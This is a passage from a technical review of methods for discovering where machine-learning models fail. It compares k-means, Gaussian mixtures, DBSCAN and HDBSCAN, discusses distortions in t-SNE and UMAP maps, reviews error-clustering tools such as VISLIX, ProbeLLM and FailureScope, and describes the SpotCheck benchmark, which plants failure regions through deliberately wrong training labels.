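For k-means, that would be a distance of only 2.5% of the map's width. A larger weight would make confidence count for more, and a large enough weight would make k-means sort the images into layers mostly by confidence rather than by what they show.

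Unlike k-means, a Gaussian mixture whose ellipses can take any shape is unaffected by stretching a coordinate, because the stretch changes the log-likelihood of every mixture by the same amount and the best mixture stays the same. In theory, it should matter whether *w* is zero, but not whether it is 0.025 or 0.1. In practice, *w* can still affect the result through the starting positions, a minimum width, or the program's restrictions on the shape of the ellipses.

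The tuning results are roughly in line with this. Adding the coordinate produced a large improvement, from 57% to 95%. Raising the weight further, to 0.05 and 0.1, gave 88% and 87%. These tests used 20 problems with one to three regions each, so the drop from 95% to 87% amounts to about three regions and could be chance.

Domino's parameter $\gamma$ seems to matter more, and it isn't a simple change of scale. In the same kind of test, Domino found 48% of the regions with $\gamma$ at 5, 72% at 10, 70% at 15 and 60% at 20. If $\gamma$ is too high, Domino can group unrelated images because the model makes the same type of mistake on them. Plumb and colleagues could tune these settings because they knew the planted regions, but someone searching for unknown failure regions can't do this.

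A method that puts too much weight on the errors may return only the wrong answers from a region, as in the example of zebras with people. Using the errors may also make two different failure regions more likely to merge, since the model has low confidence on both.

The synthetic tests were also unusually favourable to the confidence coordinate. Plumb and colleagues trained their networks on wrong labels for the planted regions, so the networks got almost everything inside those regions wrong and about 99% right elsewhere. Confidence alone therefore came close to identifying which images belonged to a failure region. Natural failure regions are rarely this distinct. On the tench map, the network's average confidence on the underwater photographs was 84%, so many of them would have had about the same confidence as ordinary tench, and adding the confidence coordinate would have done little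 to separate them.

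## Why does density-based clustering not solve the problem?

Density-based methods join nearby points, so a cluster can follow a ring or a crescent. They also don't have to divide a fixed number of centres between large and small groups. They would easily find the tight region of 50 points at 8*s*, which k-means absorbed, because it has a wide gap around it.

Density-based clustering still requires the user to decide how crowded an area must be to count as a cluster, and one threshold may not suit the whole dataset. A more basic problem is that it finds areas where the data are crowded, which need not be the areas where the model fails.

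### One radius for the whole map

DBSCAN needs two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points. A point is a *core point* if at least that many points, usually including itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other go into the same cluster, so a cluster can follow any shape until it reaches a gap wider than the radius. A *border point* has too few neighbours to be a core point but lies within the radius of one, so it joins that core point's cluster. All other points are noise.

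Suppose 15 photographs lie along a line and the minimum is three. Five are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and five more are at 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. The last five, at 30, 34, 38, 42 and 46, belong to a sparse failure region.

With a radius of 1, the photograph at 2 is a core point because those at 1 and 3 are within that distance. The photograph at 0 has only one neighbour, but it joins the cluster as a border point because that neighbour is a core point. DBSCAN finds both dense groups this way. The photographs in the failure region have no neighbours within the radius, so DBSCAN labels all five as noise. A radius of 4 would connect them, but it would also merge the dense groups, which are 3 apart.

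| Radius | Dense groups | Sparse failure region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to just under 3 | Two clusters | Noise |
| 3 to just under 4 | Joined into one | Noise |
| 4 to just under 19 | Joined into one | Found |

No single radius recovers all three groups. Malzer and Baum (2019), in *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection*, call this reliance on a single threshold DBSCAN's major weakness. This weakness matters for failure regions because rare kinds of input have fewer examples, so they are more likely to lie in sparse areas.

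### Trying every radius

HDBSCAN avoids the choice by considering every radius. It starts with each point's *core distance*, which is the distance to its *m*-th nearest neighbour. With *m* = 3, and counting the photograph itself as the first, the photograph at 38 has a core distance of 4. The one at 30, at the end of the sparse group, has a core distance of 8. The *mutual reachability distance* between two points $a$ and $b$ is the largest of three numbers:

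$$\max\{d_{\mathrm{core}}(a),\; d_{\mathrm{core}}(b),\; d(a,b)\}$$

The photographs at 30 and 34 are 4 apart, but their mutual reachability distance is 8. Using this distance pushes points in sparse areas farther from everything else, so a few stray points are less likely to connect two clusters.

HDBSCAN then lowers a distance threshold from a large value towards zero and records how the data split. In the example, all the photographs form one cluster until the threshold falls below 19, when the sparse group separates from the ten dense photographs. Below 3, the dense photographs separate into two groups of five. These splits form a tree of clusters. A split counts only if both parts have at least the *minimum cluster size*, which the user sets. If one part is smaller, the algorithm treats the other as the original cluster with some points lost to noise.

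Some clusters in the tree contain others, so HDBSCAN has to choose between them. It gives each cluster $C$ a stability score,

$$S(C)=\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon_x}-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_C}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_C$ is the threshold at which the cluster appears and $\varepsilon_x$ is the threshold at which point $x$ leaves it. A cluster scores well if many points stay together over a wide range of densities.

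The combined dense group appears at 19 and splits at 3, so its stability is 10 × (1/3 − 1/19), or about 2.8. Each of the two smaller dense groups appears at 3, loses its two end points at 2 and the other three at 1, so its stability is 2 × (1/2 − 1/3) + 3 × (1 − 1/3), or about 2.3. Their total of about 4.7 is higher than 2.8, so HDBSCAN keeps them separate. The sparse group's stability is only 0.7, but its branch of the tree has no alternative cluster, so HDBSCAN returns it too. HDBSCAN therefore finds all three groups, which DBSCAN could not do with any radius.

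### Noise or micro-clusters

The hard choice is now the minimum cluster size. With a minimum of six, HDBSCAN would have missed the sparse group, because it would have treated the group's five photographs as points dropping out of the larger cluster.

With a very low minimum, HDBSCAN can return small clusters that are only chance clumps, because points in a crowded area are never perfectly evenly spaced. Someone looking for failure regions then has to go through many fragments, as with k-means and a large *k*.

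Most programs also let the user set the number of neighbours for the core distance separately. Raising this number restricts clusters to denser areas and leaves more points as noise. The best settings depend on the data. In *Significance Mode Analysis (SigMA) for hierarchical structures* (2022), astronomers tried minimum cluster sizes from 20 to 100 and found that 60 worked best for a sample of open star clusters and 24 for a sample of compact ones. A region of 40 points could count as a cluster with a minimum of 24, but not with a minimum of 60.

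Malzer and Baum show the trade-off with about 2,800 pick-up and drop-off points from a ride-pooling service, where even groups of four or five points mattered. With a minimum cluster size of four, HDBSCAN found the small groups along the streets but broke the crowded area around the train station into very many tiny clusters. A higher minimum would have fixed this, but it would also have lost small groups or merged them into distant clusters. DBSCAN\*, a version of DBSCAN that treats border points as noise, handled the station well with a radius of five metres but missed four groups in sparser places.

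A hybrid method adds a distance threshold to HDBSCAN's tree. Clusters that separate only below this distance stay together, while the rest of the tree works as before. With a threshold of five metres, the hybrid kept the small groups and avoided the fragments around the station.

Malzer and Baum also tested the methods on two datasets with known groups, one artificial and one of radar reflections from pedestrians and vehicles. The table shows the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement with the known groups and is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for chance-level agreement. It also shows the share of points each method put in a cluster.

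| Method | Artificial data: index | Artificial data: points in clusters | Radar data: index | Radar data: points in clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HDBSCAN | 0.28 | 75% | 0.80 | 92% |
| DBSCAN\* | 1 | 98% | 1 | 100% |
| Hybrid | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

DBSCAN\* has a perfect index score on the artificial data even though it marked one whole cluster as noise. The index ignores noise points, so a method can miss a small region entirely without lowering its score. Anyone comparing density-based methods for slice discovery should therefore also check which points each method marked as noise.

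The hybrid's results suggest that the trade-off is partly avoidable. Malzer and Baum picked the thresholds whose clusters best matched the true groups, which isn't possible when the groups are unknown, but the choice did not have to be precise. On the artificial data, any threshold from 0.1 to 0.38 gave the hybrid's best result, while DBSCAN\* needed a radius between 0.34 and 0.38.

A threshold is harder to choose in an embedding, where distances have no familiar unit such as metres. It also stops the hybrid from splitting a crowded area into finer groups. In the worked example, a threshold of 5 would join the two dense groups again, because they separate only at 3. If one of them were a failure region, the hybrid would merge it into a larger cluster.

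### Crowded areas and failing areas

So far, the failure region has been a separate group of points. Suppose instead that 10,000 photographs fill an area evenly. The model gets 60% of them wrong in one corner, which contains 500 photographs, and 5% wrong everywhere else. The corner is a serious failure region, but it is as dense as its surroundings and no gap separates it from them. A density-based method will therefore return all 10,000 photographs as one cluster, with an unremarkable error rate of 7.75%.

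K-means might do better here. With 20 centres, it would cut the area into pieces of about 500 photographs, and one of them might lie mostly inside the failing corner. The cuts would be arbitrary, but that piece could still reveal a high error rate that a single cluster covering the whole area would hide.

Real data can form one connected mass like this. In *Clustering without clusters*, von Wegner and Hermann (2026) studied recordings of electrical activity in the brain, which researchers commonly divide into four or more types with k-means. When they ran HDBSCAN on 125,000 voltage patterns from 50 people, it returned a single cluster and no noise points. It recovered the correct number of groups from artificial data with four to eight separate groups and the same number of dimensions, so it can find groups in data of this kind. However, they used a distance threshold to prevent micro-clusters,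 which makes a single cluster more likely.

It isn't known how often embeddings of test data look like this. The blurred region of baseball gloves on Plumb and colleagues' map is a likely example.

### Clustering only the errors

One response is to cluster only the model's errors. In the example, this leaves 300 errors in the corner and 475 spread over an area 19 times as large. Errors are 12 times as dense in the corner as elsewhere, so HDBSCAN has a good chance of finding the ones in the corner.

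But errors can be crowded for two reasons, because

$$\text{density of errors}=\text{density of data}\times\text{error rate}$$

If another part of the map had 12 times as many photographs in the same amount of space and an error rate of 5%, its errors would be as dense as those in the failing corner. Clustering only the errors would return both regions, although the 5% region contains a common kind of photograph on which the model does as well as usual. Each group would also contain only errors, so the method has to add back correctly handled examples to estimate an error rate.

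*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applies density-based clustering to the errors of object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects they find in an image. It collects the false positives (boxes that don't correctly mark a real object) and the false negatives (objects the detector missed). It represents each error by an embedding of the object and its surroundings, compresses the embeddings to ten dimensions with UMAP, and runs HDBSCAN. For a car detector with 395 errors, it returned 13 groups, including one of errors at airports and one of errors involving motorcycles.

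VISLIX then adds nearby correct detections to each group. It calculates the average distance from an error in the group to the nearest other error, and adds any correct detection closer than this to one of the errors. It can then report the group's recall and precision (the share of the detector's boxes that are right). The motorcycle group had a precision of only 0.12.

These figures depend on the distance rule as well as on the detector. If correct detections and errors were evenly mixed, roughly half of the correct ones would lie farther than average from the nearest error, and VISLIX would leave them out, making the group look worse than it was. The figures are probably good enough for ranking groups, but they are not reliable estimates of how often the detector fails.

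*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. Its system generates new test questions, partly by looking for new topics and partly by varying earlier questions. It embeds each failure as the question plus a description of what went wrong, and clusters the failures with HDBSCAN. To describe a cluster, it gives a language model some typical failures, along with others from the cluster's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly.

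The correct answers help show where a failure stops, but they don't give an error rate for the cluster. The clusters also depend on where ProbeLLM searched. If it writes many variations of one question that the model got wrong, the resulting failures will probably lie close together and can form a cluster, even if users would rarely ask anything like it.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) keeps some of the successes. Saban ran 18 language models on 2,664 tasks and selected the 1,253 that at least one of four leading models failed. Each task's embedding consists mainly of the pass-or-fail results of all 18 models, with a small contribution from its text. A group can therefore contain tasks that a particular model passed, and the group's failure rate is easy to calculate.

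The selection raises these rates, though, because it leaves out the tasks that all four leading models passed. Claude Sonnet failed 36% of all the tasks but 77% of the selected ones, so a group on which it fails 77% of the time is only average for this set.

### What happens to the noise points

In ProbeLLM, HDBSCAN marked between 31.7% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 50.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of failures as noise, across the five tested models for which Huang and colleagues report this figure. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it put about 150 failures into 11 clusters and left out about as many. The failures marked as noise stay in the list of individual failures, but ProbeLLM describes only clusters, so someone who reads only the descriptions would not learn about them.

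Huang and colleagues treat a low noise rate as a sign of quality. With Llama 3.1 8B as the tested model, ProbeLLM's rate was 37.0%, compared with 60.9% and 77.2% for two earlier methods. Some noise is desirable, since models make isolated mistakes that belong to no pattern. But HDBSCAN can't distinguish an isolated mistake from a failure in a real region with only two or three examples. Human reviewers found ProbeLLM's clusters coherent, but this doesn't show whether the failures outside the clusters had patterns too.

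FailureScope left only 3.0% of its tasks as noise, but the share rose to 20.3% when the embedding used only pass-or-fail results and to 45.2% when it used only text. The text-only embedding is closest to what a developer with a single model would have, because the pass-or-fail embedding requires results from many models on the same tasks. FailureScope names and describes its clusters, but Saban mentions no separate step for examining the noise.

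VISLIX is the only one of the three that shows users the noise points. It leaves them out of its groups but plots them in grey on a two-dimensional map, where a user can draw around any area and save it as a new group. While examining a person detector, one of the six experts who tried the tool noticed a dense cluster, mostly pictures of people with horses, that the algorithm had not returned. The expert saved it as a group, and VISLIX calculated a precision of 0.32.

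In this case, a person found a dense-looking group that a density-based method had missed. HDBSCAN ran in ten dimensions, while the expert looked at a separate two-dimensional map, so the group may have been less distinct in the ten-dimensional space. The settings could also be responsible, because Yan and colleagues chose them with the silhouette score, which rewards compact, well-separated clusters and doesn't measure whether the detector fails on them.

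Another expert used a text search instead of the map to collect errors on cars in snow. The resulting group had five false positives and eight false negatives, and its reported precision of 0.38 and recall of 0.27 imply only three correct detections. The group is too small to show how badly the detector does in snow, but it does show that a text search can collect related examples without requiring them to form a dense cluster.

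### Oversized clusters and changing counts

FailureScope had a low noise share, but not all its clusters were useful. One contained 278 tasks, or 22% of the total. Saban split it in two. A language model checked a sample of tasks from the two parts and rated only 30% as matching their group's description, compared with 93% for clusters of arithmetic problems. Although the check used an earlier version of the clusters, it suggests that the method had merged many different failures into one group.

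The number of clusters also varied somewhat between runs. Saban's main run produced 25, and a second run produced 23, with 30 tasks as noise. Saban attributes the difference to random variation in HDBSCAN. The earlier UMAP compression is a more likely source, since UMAP uses random numbers and HDBSCAN normally doesn't. When Saban kept the embedding fixed and resampled the tasks, the clusters hardly changed, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.99.

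Other choices, such as how to fill in missing results, had larger effects. More than half of the pass-or-fail results were missing because 12 of the 18 models had results on only three of the six benchmarks. Saban filled each gap with the model's average. Other methods gave 10 to 14 clusters instead of 25.

A separate test of minimum cluster sizes from 5 to 30 gave only 7 to 10 clusters. Saban explains that these were counted before oversized clusters were split, but the only split the paper describes divides one cluster into two. That would not turn 9 clusters into 25, so it isn't clear how stable the final groups are.

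Huang and colleagues tested ProbeLLM's stability by trying five values for each of HDBSCAN's two main settings. For pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination of settings, they measured how often the pairs stayed together under the others. The averages for four tested models ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. Huang and colleagues call this high stability, but at the lower end, pairs grouped by one combination stayed together under only slightly more than half of the others on average.

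Saban also applied FailureScope to 363 longer conversations, using only the pass-or-fail results of five models. HDBSCAN found six clusters and left about 26% of the conversations as noise. The largest cluster contained 162 conversations that all five models had failed, covering a variety of skills. Five pass-or-fail results allow only 32 different patterns, so conversations that every model fails end up in the same place whatever they are about. HDBSCAN detects this dense area but can't separate the kinds of failure within it, because the pass-or-fail results don't distinguish them.

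## Can the shapes on a two-dimensional map be trusted?

The expert found the pictures of people with horses by drawing around them on a two-dimensional map, and Plumb and colleagues' proposal depends on similar maps. An embedding often has hundreds of numbers per image and a map has only two, so some distortion is unavoidable. A cluster or gap on a map may exist in the embedding, or the program that drew the map may have introduced it.

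### How t-SNE draws a map

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced what became the standard method. It starts by turning distances in the embedding into probabilities. For an image $x_i$, the probability of picking another image $x_j$ as its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

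The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. With $\sigma_i = 1$ and three other images at distances 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities are about 81%, 18% and 1%.

The user sets the widths indirectly by choosing a *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of neighbours each image should have. In the example it is about 1.7, because nearly all the probability falls on two images. Typical values are between 5 and 50. t-SNE adjusts each image's width to reach the chosen perplexity, so the widths are small in crowded areas and large in sparse ones. As a result, a tight group and a loose one can look equally dense on the map.

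Perplexity also affects where t-SNE places small failure regions. In an isolated group of ten images, each image has only nine neighbours. With a perplexity of 30, t-SNE has to increase $\sigma_i$ until some of the probability falls on images outside the group, which pulls the group towards the rest of the data.

For $n$ images, t-SNE averages the two directions, $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$. It then calculates similar probabilities from the positions $y_i$ on the map:

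$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

Starting from random positions, it moves the points step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This penalises two kinds of mistake unequally. Placing close neighbours far apart costs a lot, while placing distant images close together costs little.

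In t-SNE, the probabilities on the map fall more slowly with distance than those in the embedding. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this because a flat map has too little room. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from each other, but on a plane only three can. The slower fall lets t-SNE place moderately distant images much farther apart. This opens gaps that make groups easy to see, but the width of the gaps does not measure distance in the embedding.

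UMAP builds a graph that links each image to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points so that linked images end up close together. *Interpretable dimensionality reduction of single cell transcriptome data with deep generative models* (Ding, Condon and Shah, 2018) introduces scvis, which trains one neural network to compress each example to two coordinates and another to reconstruct the example from them. The training objective also includes the divergence that t-SNE minimises. Once trained, the first network can place new examples on an existing map, which standard t-SNE can't do.

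### When separate groups stay separate

t-SNE provably works under favourable conditions. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) showed that each well-separated cluster shrinks to a small ball on the map in an early phase of t-SNE. The proof did not rule out two balls landing in the same place, though random starting positions make this extremely unlikely. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) then proved that if all the clusters are round and well separated, t-SNE will very probably show each one separately.

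The second proof excludes many small or oddly shaped failure regions. It requires every cluster to have at least a tenth of the average number of points. In the earlier example of a region of 50 points next to a cloud of 10,000, the average is 5,025, so a cluster would need at least 503 points. The proof also requires the distances within a cluster to be fairly similar, which rules out strips and crescents. t-SNE may still show the excluded regions correctly, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

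Two-dimensional maps can distort even simple shapes. When Linderman and Steinerberger ran t-SNE with its usual settings on points along a straight line in three dimensions, the random start left the line tangled, and the algorithm could not untangle it. Different settings fixed this. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, found that UMAP could break a rolled-up sheet into separate islands, depending on the chosen number of neighbours. Someone looking for failure regions could mistake the pieces of one region for several regions.

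### What a map can't show

These proofs show that clustered data will produce a clustered map. A person looking at a map has to reason in the opposite direction, from the map to the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that this inference can be badly wrong.

By their Theorem 3, for any dataset with well-separated clusters, there is another in which the same clusters are barely separate and which has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps. This is because adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor, $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels.

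Suppose images in the same group are 1 apart and images in different groups are 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 99 to each squared distance gives 100 and 108, and the distances become 10 and about 10.4. Images in different groups were three times as far apart as images in the same group, and now they are only about 4% farther apart. The t-SNE map can still look exactly the same.

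A wide gap around a small cluster therefore doesn't show that the cluster is far from everything else in the embedding. An algorithm that works on the original distances might have trouble finding the cluster. But adding a constant doesn't change the order of the distances, so every image keeps the same nearest neighbours. For someone looking for a failure region, those neighbours probably matter more than the size of the gap. Bergam and colleagues also acknowledge that ignoring a constant can help filter out noise, since random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance.

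According to Theorem 5, any two maps that t-SNE can produce, however different, could have come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by less than 1%, or by any smaller margin. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this instability with 200 points that were all the same distance apart. Tiny changes to the points produced strikingly different maps.

The proof doesn't show that every dataset is this unstable, because it uses points that are all almost equally far apart, so tiny differences decide which ones count as neighbours. High-dimensional data can come close to this. Mapping one class at a time may make the problem worse, because it removes the large differences between classes. If so, the exact outline of an oddly shaped region could depend on very small differences in the embedding, and a person who carefully traces it may be tracing a shape that arose by chance.

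Adding a single point can also hide groups on a map. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed them as two groups. They then added one point at the average of all the others. It became the nearest neighbour of most of them, and the map no longer showed two groups. With embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles, adding 220 such points halved a measure of how well the map separated the topics.

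Theorem 9 shows that however far an outlier is from the other points in the embedding, the gap around it on a large t-SNE map can be at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the map (or about 3.3 units, if the rest is less than one unit wide). In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the width. The limit exists because van der Maaten and Hinton averaged the two directions of the neighbour probabilities so that even an outlier would have a definite place on the map. The averaging gives every point a minimum total probability, which pulls an outlier towards the other points.

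A rare, scattered failure region could disappear on a two-dimensional map. Bergam and colleagues mapped 5,050 points from a dataset of financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent points apart from the others, but t-SNE mixed them in. If a failure region were mixed in this way, nobody could recover it by redrawing a boundary on the map.

t-SNE can also make scattered points look like a cluster. Ding and colleagues simulated six clusters with 200 outliers spread evenly around them. t-SNE gathered the outliers into several compact clusters next to the real ones, where a person could easily take them for small failure regions, while scvis left them scattered. This is some reason to believe Plumb and colleagues' impression, from an scvis map, that the frisbee photographs were outliers. But it is a single simulation by the developers of scvis.

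The three theorems apply only to t-SNE. Their proofs don't carry over directly to scvis, because its training objective has other terms besides t-SNE's divergence. In a few experiments by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP also drew similar clusters for a barely separated version of a dataset and was unstable when all the points were almost equally far apart, but a single added point had less effect on UMAP than on t-SNE.

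### The elephant

Biologists use these maps to look for cell types, but disagree about how useful the maps are. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest neighbours in the original data. Typically, fewer than half were the same. They also wrote a program that arranges cells in any chosen shape, such as an elephant, and found that the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive for exploring data.

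Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but argued that distances are the wrong thing to measure. They tested how well they could predict a cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours on the map. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% of the time with the elephant or two-dimensional PCA. Every map kept less than 40% of the nearest neighbours from the original data. A cell's neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map were therefore usually the same type of cell, but often not its nearest neighbours in the original data.

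The cell types in these datasets came from clustering, so the comparison could favour maps that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated it on simulated data with known types and reached the same conclusion.

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, proved that for almost all patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points apart grows with the logarithm of the number of points. Two or three dimensions are therefore not enough for large datasets with such patterns. If the data have very distinct clusters and the map can place some non-neighbours close together, the minimum they proved depends mainly on the number of clusters. This helps explain how a map can show the clusters correctly but get many individual neighbours wrong.

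The reply by Lause and colleagues is convincing for common types, but their accuracy figure is an average over all cells. A map could scatter a type that makes up 1% of the cells and still score above 90%, so the figure is weak evidence about small failure regions.

Both sides advise against using map coordinates for further calculations. PlaneSpot does exactly that when it runs a Gaussian mixture on a map.

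### How well clustering works on a map

Plumb and colleagues varied both the number of dimensions in PlaneSpot and the compression method. The table shows the discovery rate, which is the share of planted failure regions that the returned groups covered, with standard errors in parentheses. The tests included 50 problems with synthetic images and 65 with COCO photographs.

| Compression | Dimensions | Synthetic images | COCO photographs |
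| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| scvis | 2 | 0.85 (0.045) | 0.48 (0.047) |
| scvis | 4 | 0.86 (0.043) | Not tested |
| scvis | 8 | 0.66 (0.059) | Not tested |
| scvis | 16 | 0.53 (0.066) | Not tested |
| PCA | 2 | 0.70 (0.062) | 0.33 (0.047) |
| t-SNE | 2 | 0.86 (0.040) | 0.48 (0.048) |

Despite their distortions, t-SNE and scvis maps kept enough information for PlaneSpot to find most of the planted regions in the synthetic images. Both gave better results than PCA, although PCA preserves distances better in the biologists' comparisons. Exaggerated gaps may help, because a Gaussian mixture can separate a group more easily when it has empty space around it.

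The BIC penalty in the clustering step may have caused the lower rates with 8 and 16 dimensions, so those rates don't show that a two-dimensional map contains more information.

The planted regions were also unusually easy to map. The networks had learned wrong answers for them, so the embeddings had to separate these images from others of the same class. They may not separate a natural failure region this way. On the COCO photographs, where the networks learned the planted errors less reliably, PlaneSpot missed about half of the regions even with more lenient thresholds.

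These tests measured how well an algorithm, rather than a person, could use a map. The closest evidence about people comes from Plumb and colleagues, who inspected ten synthetic problems and in eight could easily tell apart by eye the planted regions that PlaneSpot had merged. They concluded that the regions were also separate in the original embedding. This is right in that the regions' embeddings must have differed, since scvis had no other information about which images belonged to which region. But the map doesn't show how large the difference was, and a user who didn't already know where the planted regions were might not have known which gaps mattered.

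### Why a distorted map can still help

A map can be wrong in many places and still be useful for search, because the user only needs suggestions about where to look. A false cluster wastes the user's time on photographs that have nothing in common. A false gap may split a failure region in two, but a person can notice that the photographs on both sides show the same thing. Mixing a failure region into its surroundings is a worse error, because the user then has no reason to look there. A map with no suspicious groups is therefore not good evidence that the model has no failure regions.

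Colouring the points by confidence can draw attention to a region, but it doesn't independently confirm that the region is real. If the map comes from the classifier's own embedding, the network calculates its confidence from that same embedding. Low-confidence images will therefore tend to lie near each other even if they share no describable property. The user still has to check the photographs for one.

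### Checking a group

The simplest way to check a map is to redraw it with a different random seed. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) ran UMAP on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. Some maps hardly changed between runs, while others changed a lot. For one dataset of circles in three dimensions, even the number of visible clusters varied.

A group that appears in every run can still be false. When the same researchers mapped a single bell-shaped cloud 1,000 times, the maps were almost identical, but they always showed dense and sparse patches that were only noise. The researchers also recommend changing the data slightly, by adding noise or leaving some points out. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the problem of false patches with little effect on map quality. Leaving points out is riskier for small regions, because a random half of the data would contain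 only about five points from a region of ten.

It also helps to map the same data with another method. A group that appears with both t-SNE and UMAP is weaker evidence than it seems, because both are designed to keep near neighbours together. PCA works differently and may show outliers that t-SNE hides, though it can also merge groups that t-SNE separates. Running a clustering algorithm isn't always an independent check either, because common software for single-cell data uses the same neighbour graph for the clustering and the map, as Chari and Pachter point out.

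A more direct check uses the original embedding. For a group of 40 images on the map, a user could find each image's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding and count how many are also in the group. The right comparison is with other patches of 40 on the same map, because the map was designed to keep neighbours together and almost any patch will score higher than 40 images chosen at random. To distinguish a wide gap from a narrow one, the user has to compare the actual distances, since the datasets in Theorem 3 have the same order of neighbours and so would give the same count.

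The neighbour graph can also help explain why a group looks split. In an example from *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), UMAP drew one class in several pieces. The graph had too few links between members of that class, so the layout wasn't the only cause. In the same map, points from another class appeared in the middle of a class with plenty of links. This didn't happen in a second run with the same settings, so the layout probably caused it.

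Finally, the user can test the group on new data. If the map was made with scvis, the test can include placing new images on it. Ding and colleagues trained scvis on 2,200 simulated points and used it to place 22,000 new ones. A classifier that used the nearest old points on the map assigned 98% of the new points to the correct group.

However, new images landing inside an outline prove little on their own. When Chari and Pachter placed evenly spread random points on a UMAP map fitted to cells, the points took on a structure like that of the cells. The user has to check whether the new images share the supposed property and how often the model gets them wrong. Collecting new photographs from a written description, as Plumb and colleagues did for the tench, avoids relying on the map.

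## How much do clustering methods miss when the true regions are known?

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's failure regions, so nobody can measure what share a clustering method misses. *Evaluating Systemic Error Detection Methods using Synthetic Images* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem with SpotCheck, a test that uses networks trained to fail on kinds of image chosen in advance. Plumb and colleagues expanded SpotCheck for the 2023 journal version, which also proposes human refinement and is the source of the main figures below.

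### Planting a failure region

The images in SpotCheck are simple drawings, each with some mix of squares, rectangles, circles and text on a plain or speckled background. A ResNet-18, a small standard image network, has to tell whether each image contains a square. Six to eight features, such as whether a circle is present or whether the square is blue or orange, vary at random with equal odds.

A planted region is a combination of five to seven features, for example orange striped squares with text on a speckled background. Plumb and colleagues gave every training image in the region the wrong label, so the network learned to predict "no square" there. The test images kept their correct labels. They made 100 configurations, each with its own drawings, network and one to three planted regions. They used another 20 to tune the methods.

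Each extra feature roughly halves the size of a region. If one of the features is the presence of a square, a five-feature region holds about 1 in 16 of the test images with squares, and a seven-feature region about 1 in 64. The methods searched only the images with squares and could return at most ten groups.

### Scoring the returned groups

A returned group's precision for a region $R$ is the share of the group's images that lie in $R$. In the synthetic tests, a group $G_k$ counts towards a region only if its precision is above 80%. The region's coverage is the share of its images that these groups contain between them:

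$$\text{coverage}(R)=\frac{\left|R\cap\bigcup_{k:\,\text{precision}(G_k,R)>0.8}G_k\right|}{|R|}$$

The method has found the region if coverage is also above 80%. The discovery rate is the share of planted regions it finds. Combining groups makes sense because a user who sees one group of squares with blue circles and another with orange circles can work out that the circle's colour doesn't matter.

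Suppose a model fails on 100 photographs of elephants with people and on 40 photographs of zebras, and a method returns four groups in this order:

| Group | Images | Elephants with people | Zebras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 48 | 40 | 0 |
| 4 | 55 | 15 | 40 |

Groups 1 and 3 have precisions of 90% and 83% for the elephants, and together they contain 85 of the 100 photographs, so the method has found that region. Every zebra is in group 4, but zebras make up only 73% of it. The method has therefore missed the zebras, and its discovery rate is 50%.

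The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that don't count towards any region. Plumb and colleagues calculate it only down to the last group that contributes to the discovery rate, so useless groups further down the list don't affect it. In the example, that last group is group 3, and the false discovery rate is one in three.

As Zhang et al. point out, true and returned groups can split or merge, so recall depends on the rule for matching them. If both thresholds were 50%, group 4 would count towards the zebras and the discovery rate in the example would be 100%.

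### Spotlight and Barlow

SpotCheck compares four methods. PlaneSpot and Domino are the Gaussian-mixture methods described earlier. Spotlight and Barlow work differently.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for one ball-shaped part of the embedding where the model does badly. An image at position $x_i$ gets the weight

$$k_i=\max(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\;0)$$

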